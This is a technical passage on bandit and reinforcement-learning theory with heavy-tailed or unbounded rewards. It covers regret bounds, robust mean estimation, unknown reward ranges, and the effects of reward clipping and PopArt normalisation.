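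Many algorithms give each machine an index, equal to its estimated average reward plus a margin for uncertainty, and play the machine with the highest index. The margin shrinks as the agent plays the machine more often. *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (2020) gives the standard results for rewards in a known range, such as 0 to 1. Over T plays, regret grows in proportion to ln T for any fixed set of machines, and in proportion to √T if the machines can be the worst possible ones for each T.

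Rewards don't have to be bounded for this. Most other work assumes light tails, meaning that extreme rewards are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with a known variance. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) shows that a finite variance is enough for regret of the same order. The paper also covers a weaker assumption, a limit v on the average of |X|^(1+ε), where X is the reward and ε lies between 0 and 1. For N machines, the worst-case regret is then of order

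N^(ε/(1+ε)) · T^(1/(1+ε))

and no algorithm can do better than this by more than a constant factor. With ε = 1 the formula gives √(NT). As ε approaches 0 the exponent of T approaches 1, at which point the agent may lose a fixed amount on every play and never improve.

Suppose a machine pays b^k with probability 2^-k. The average of |X|^(1+ε) is finite only if b^(1+ε) is less than 2.

| b | Average payout | Range of ε that works | Worst-case regret grows as |
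|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.3 | Up to 1 | T^0.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | Below 0.71 | Just over T^0.585 |
| 1.9 | 19 | Below 0.08 | Just over T^0.926 |
| 2 | Infinite | None | Undefined |

The last machine is the original button. Learning becomes slow well before the average payout becomes infinite.

To reach these rates, the agent must estimate averages in a way that a few huge rewards cannot distort. One method is the median of means. Suppose a machine has paid 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 900, 3, 2 and 1. The ordinary average is about 102. Splitting the payouts into three groups of three, in order, gives averages of 2, 301 and 2, whose median is 2. Another method is to discard payouts above a limit that rises as data accumulate.

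*GROS* (2024) writes out the margin that such estimates allow. After s plays of a machine, at step t, it is

v^(1/(1+ε)) · (c · ln(t²)/s)^(ε/(1+ε))

where c is a constant that depends on the estimator. Ignoring the slow growth of the logarithm, halving this margin takes 4 times as many plays if ε is 1, 8 times as many if ε is 0.5, and 2,048 times as many if ε is 0.1.

Using the ordinary average instead can make the algorithm fail. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) examines this for UCRL2, an algorithm for Markov decision processes that also acts on optimistic estimates. If the rewards have only a finite variance, the margin around an ordinary average after t observations is of order √(1/(δt)), where δ is the permitted chance of error. An algorithm that runs indefinitely has to make δ smaller over time. If δ is 1/t², the margin is of order √t, so it grows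 with the number of observations. The agent can then never rule out a bad action, and it explores at random.

Later work has sharpened these results but still needs a limit on the average of |X|^(1+ε). In *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, Agrawal, Juneja and Koolen (2021) give an algorithm whose regret matches the theoretical minimum in its leading term, provided the agent knows ε and the limit. Its index is slow to compute, so they also give a less accurate version that updates in batches.

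Researchers have extended the theory to linear bandits, where the average reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an action. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) reports that the first algorithms had regret of order d · T^((2+ε)/(2(1+ε))), which is d · T^0.75 when the variance is finite (ε = 1). The paper also describes work on symmetric noise so heavy-tailed that it has no average, such as Cauchy noise. The agent can still find the action with the best typical reward by estimating medians, but it is not maximizing expected reward, because no expected reward exists.

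### When the reward range is unknown

An agent may know that rewards are bounded without knowing the bound. *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* shows that it can still learn, but that no strategy can have both regret of order ln T for every fixed set of machines and worst-case regret of order √T. Simple strategies achieve both when the range is known.

An agent that does not know the range of rewards has to keep returning to machines that look poor. Suppose a machine has paid between 0 and 1 on each of 1,000 plays. It could also have a prize with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which the agent would probably not have seen yet. If rewards cannot exceed 1, that prize adds at most 0.0001 to the average payout. If the range is unknown, the prize could be a million, which would add 100.

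The guarantees for an unknown range also grow in proportion to the range. They hold for each set of machines separately, just as each hypothesis about the button has its own finite payment. If an agent assigns probability 2^-k to a range of 2^k for every positive integer k, the average of these guarantees over its beliefs is infinite.

### Reward clipping and normalisation

Very large rewards can make training unstable in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate values or choose actions. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games, replaces rewards above 1 with 1 and those below −1 with −1. This clipping bounds all rewards, so the ordinary contraction proof applies.

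Clipping rewards also changes the agent's goal. Rawat reports a warning by the researcher Hado van Hasselt and colleagues that an agent with clipped rewards learns to collect positive rewards often, whatever their size. For example, if rewards in a game are clipped at 1, the agent would prefer a path that gives a reward of 1 at each of five steps to a path that gives nothing for four steps and then 100.

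| Path | True discounted reward | Clipped discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at each of five steps | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 100 at the fifth step | 96.06 | 0.96 |

The second path is almost 20 times better, but an agent trained on clipped rewards prefers the first. Clipping, like the formula r/(1 + r), also changes how the agent ranks gambles. A one-in-five chance of 10 has an average value of 2, which is more than a guaranteed reward of 1, but clipping lowers that average to 0.2 and leaves the guaranteed reward at 1.

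Normalisation rescales rewards instead of clipping them. Rescaling by a fixed factor leaves the best policy unchanged, unless the method also subtracts an average and the agent's actions affect when an episode ends. But algorithms often estimate the scale during training, so the same reward can count for more early on than later.

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt, which normalises the values a network learns to predict. When the mean or scale used for normalisation changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer to keep its unnormalised predictions the same. For example, if the mean is 20 and the scale is 10, an output of 0.5 stands for a value of 25. If new data move the mean to 40 and the scale to 50, the adjusted layer outputs −0.3, which still stands for 25. According to Rawat, this allows an agent to learn from rewards of very different sizes without clipping them.

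Normalisation does not bound the rewards, however, and it works poorly if their variance is infinite. For the machine that pays 1.5^k with probability 2^-k, the measured standard deviation keeps rising as larger payments arrive, so dividing by it makes ordinary payments smaller and smaller.

Both techniques remain part of standard practice in Rawat's 2026 account. He recommends proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as one of two default algorithms to try before writing a new one. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 is one of 37 implementation details that researchers need to reproduce PPO's results on Atari games. Reward normalisation is among the additions that let PPO perform just as well without its central mechanism, a limit on how far each update can change the policy. In one of his own experiments, Rawat subtracts the mean reward from every reward to centre them near zero.
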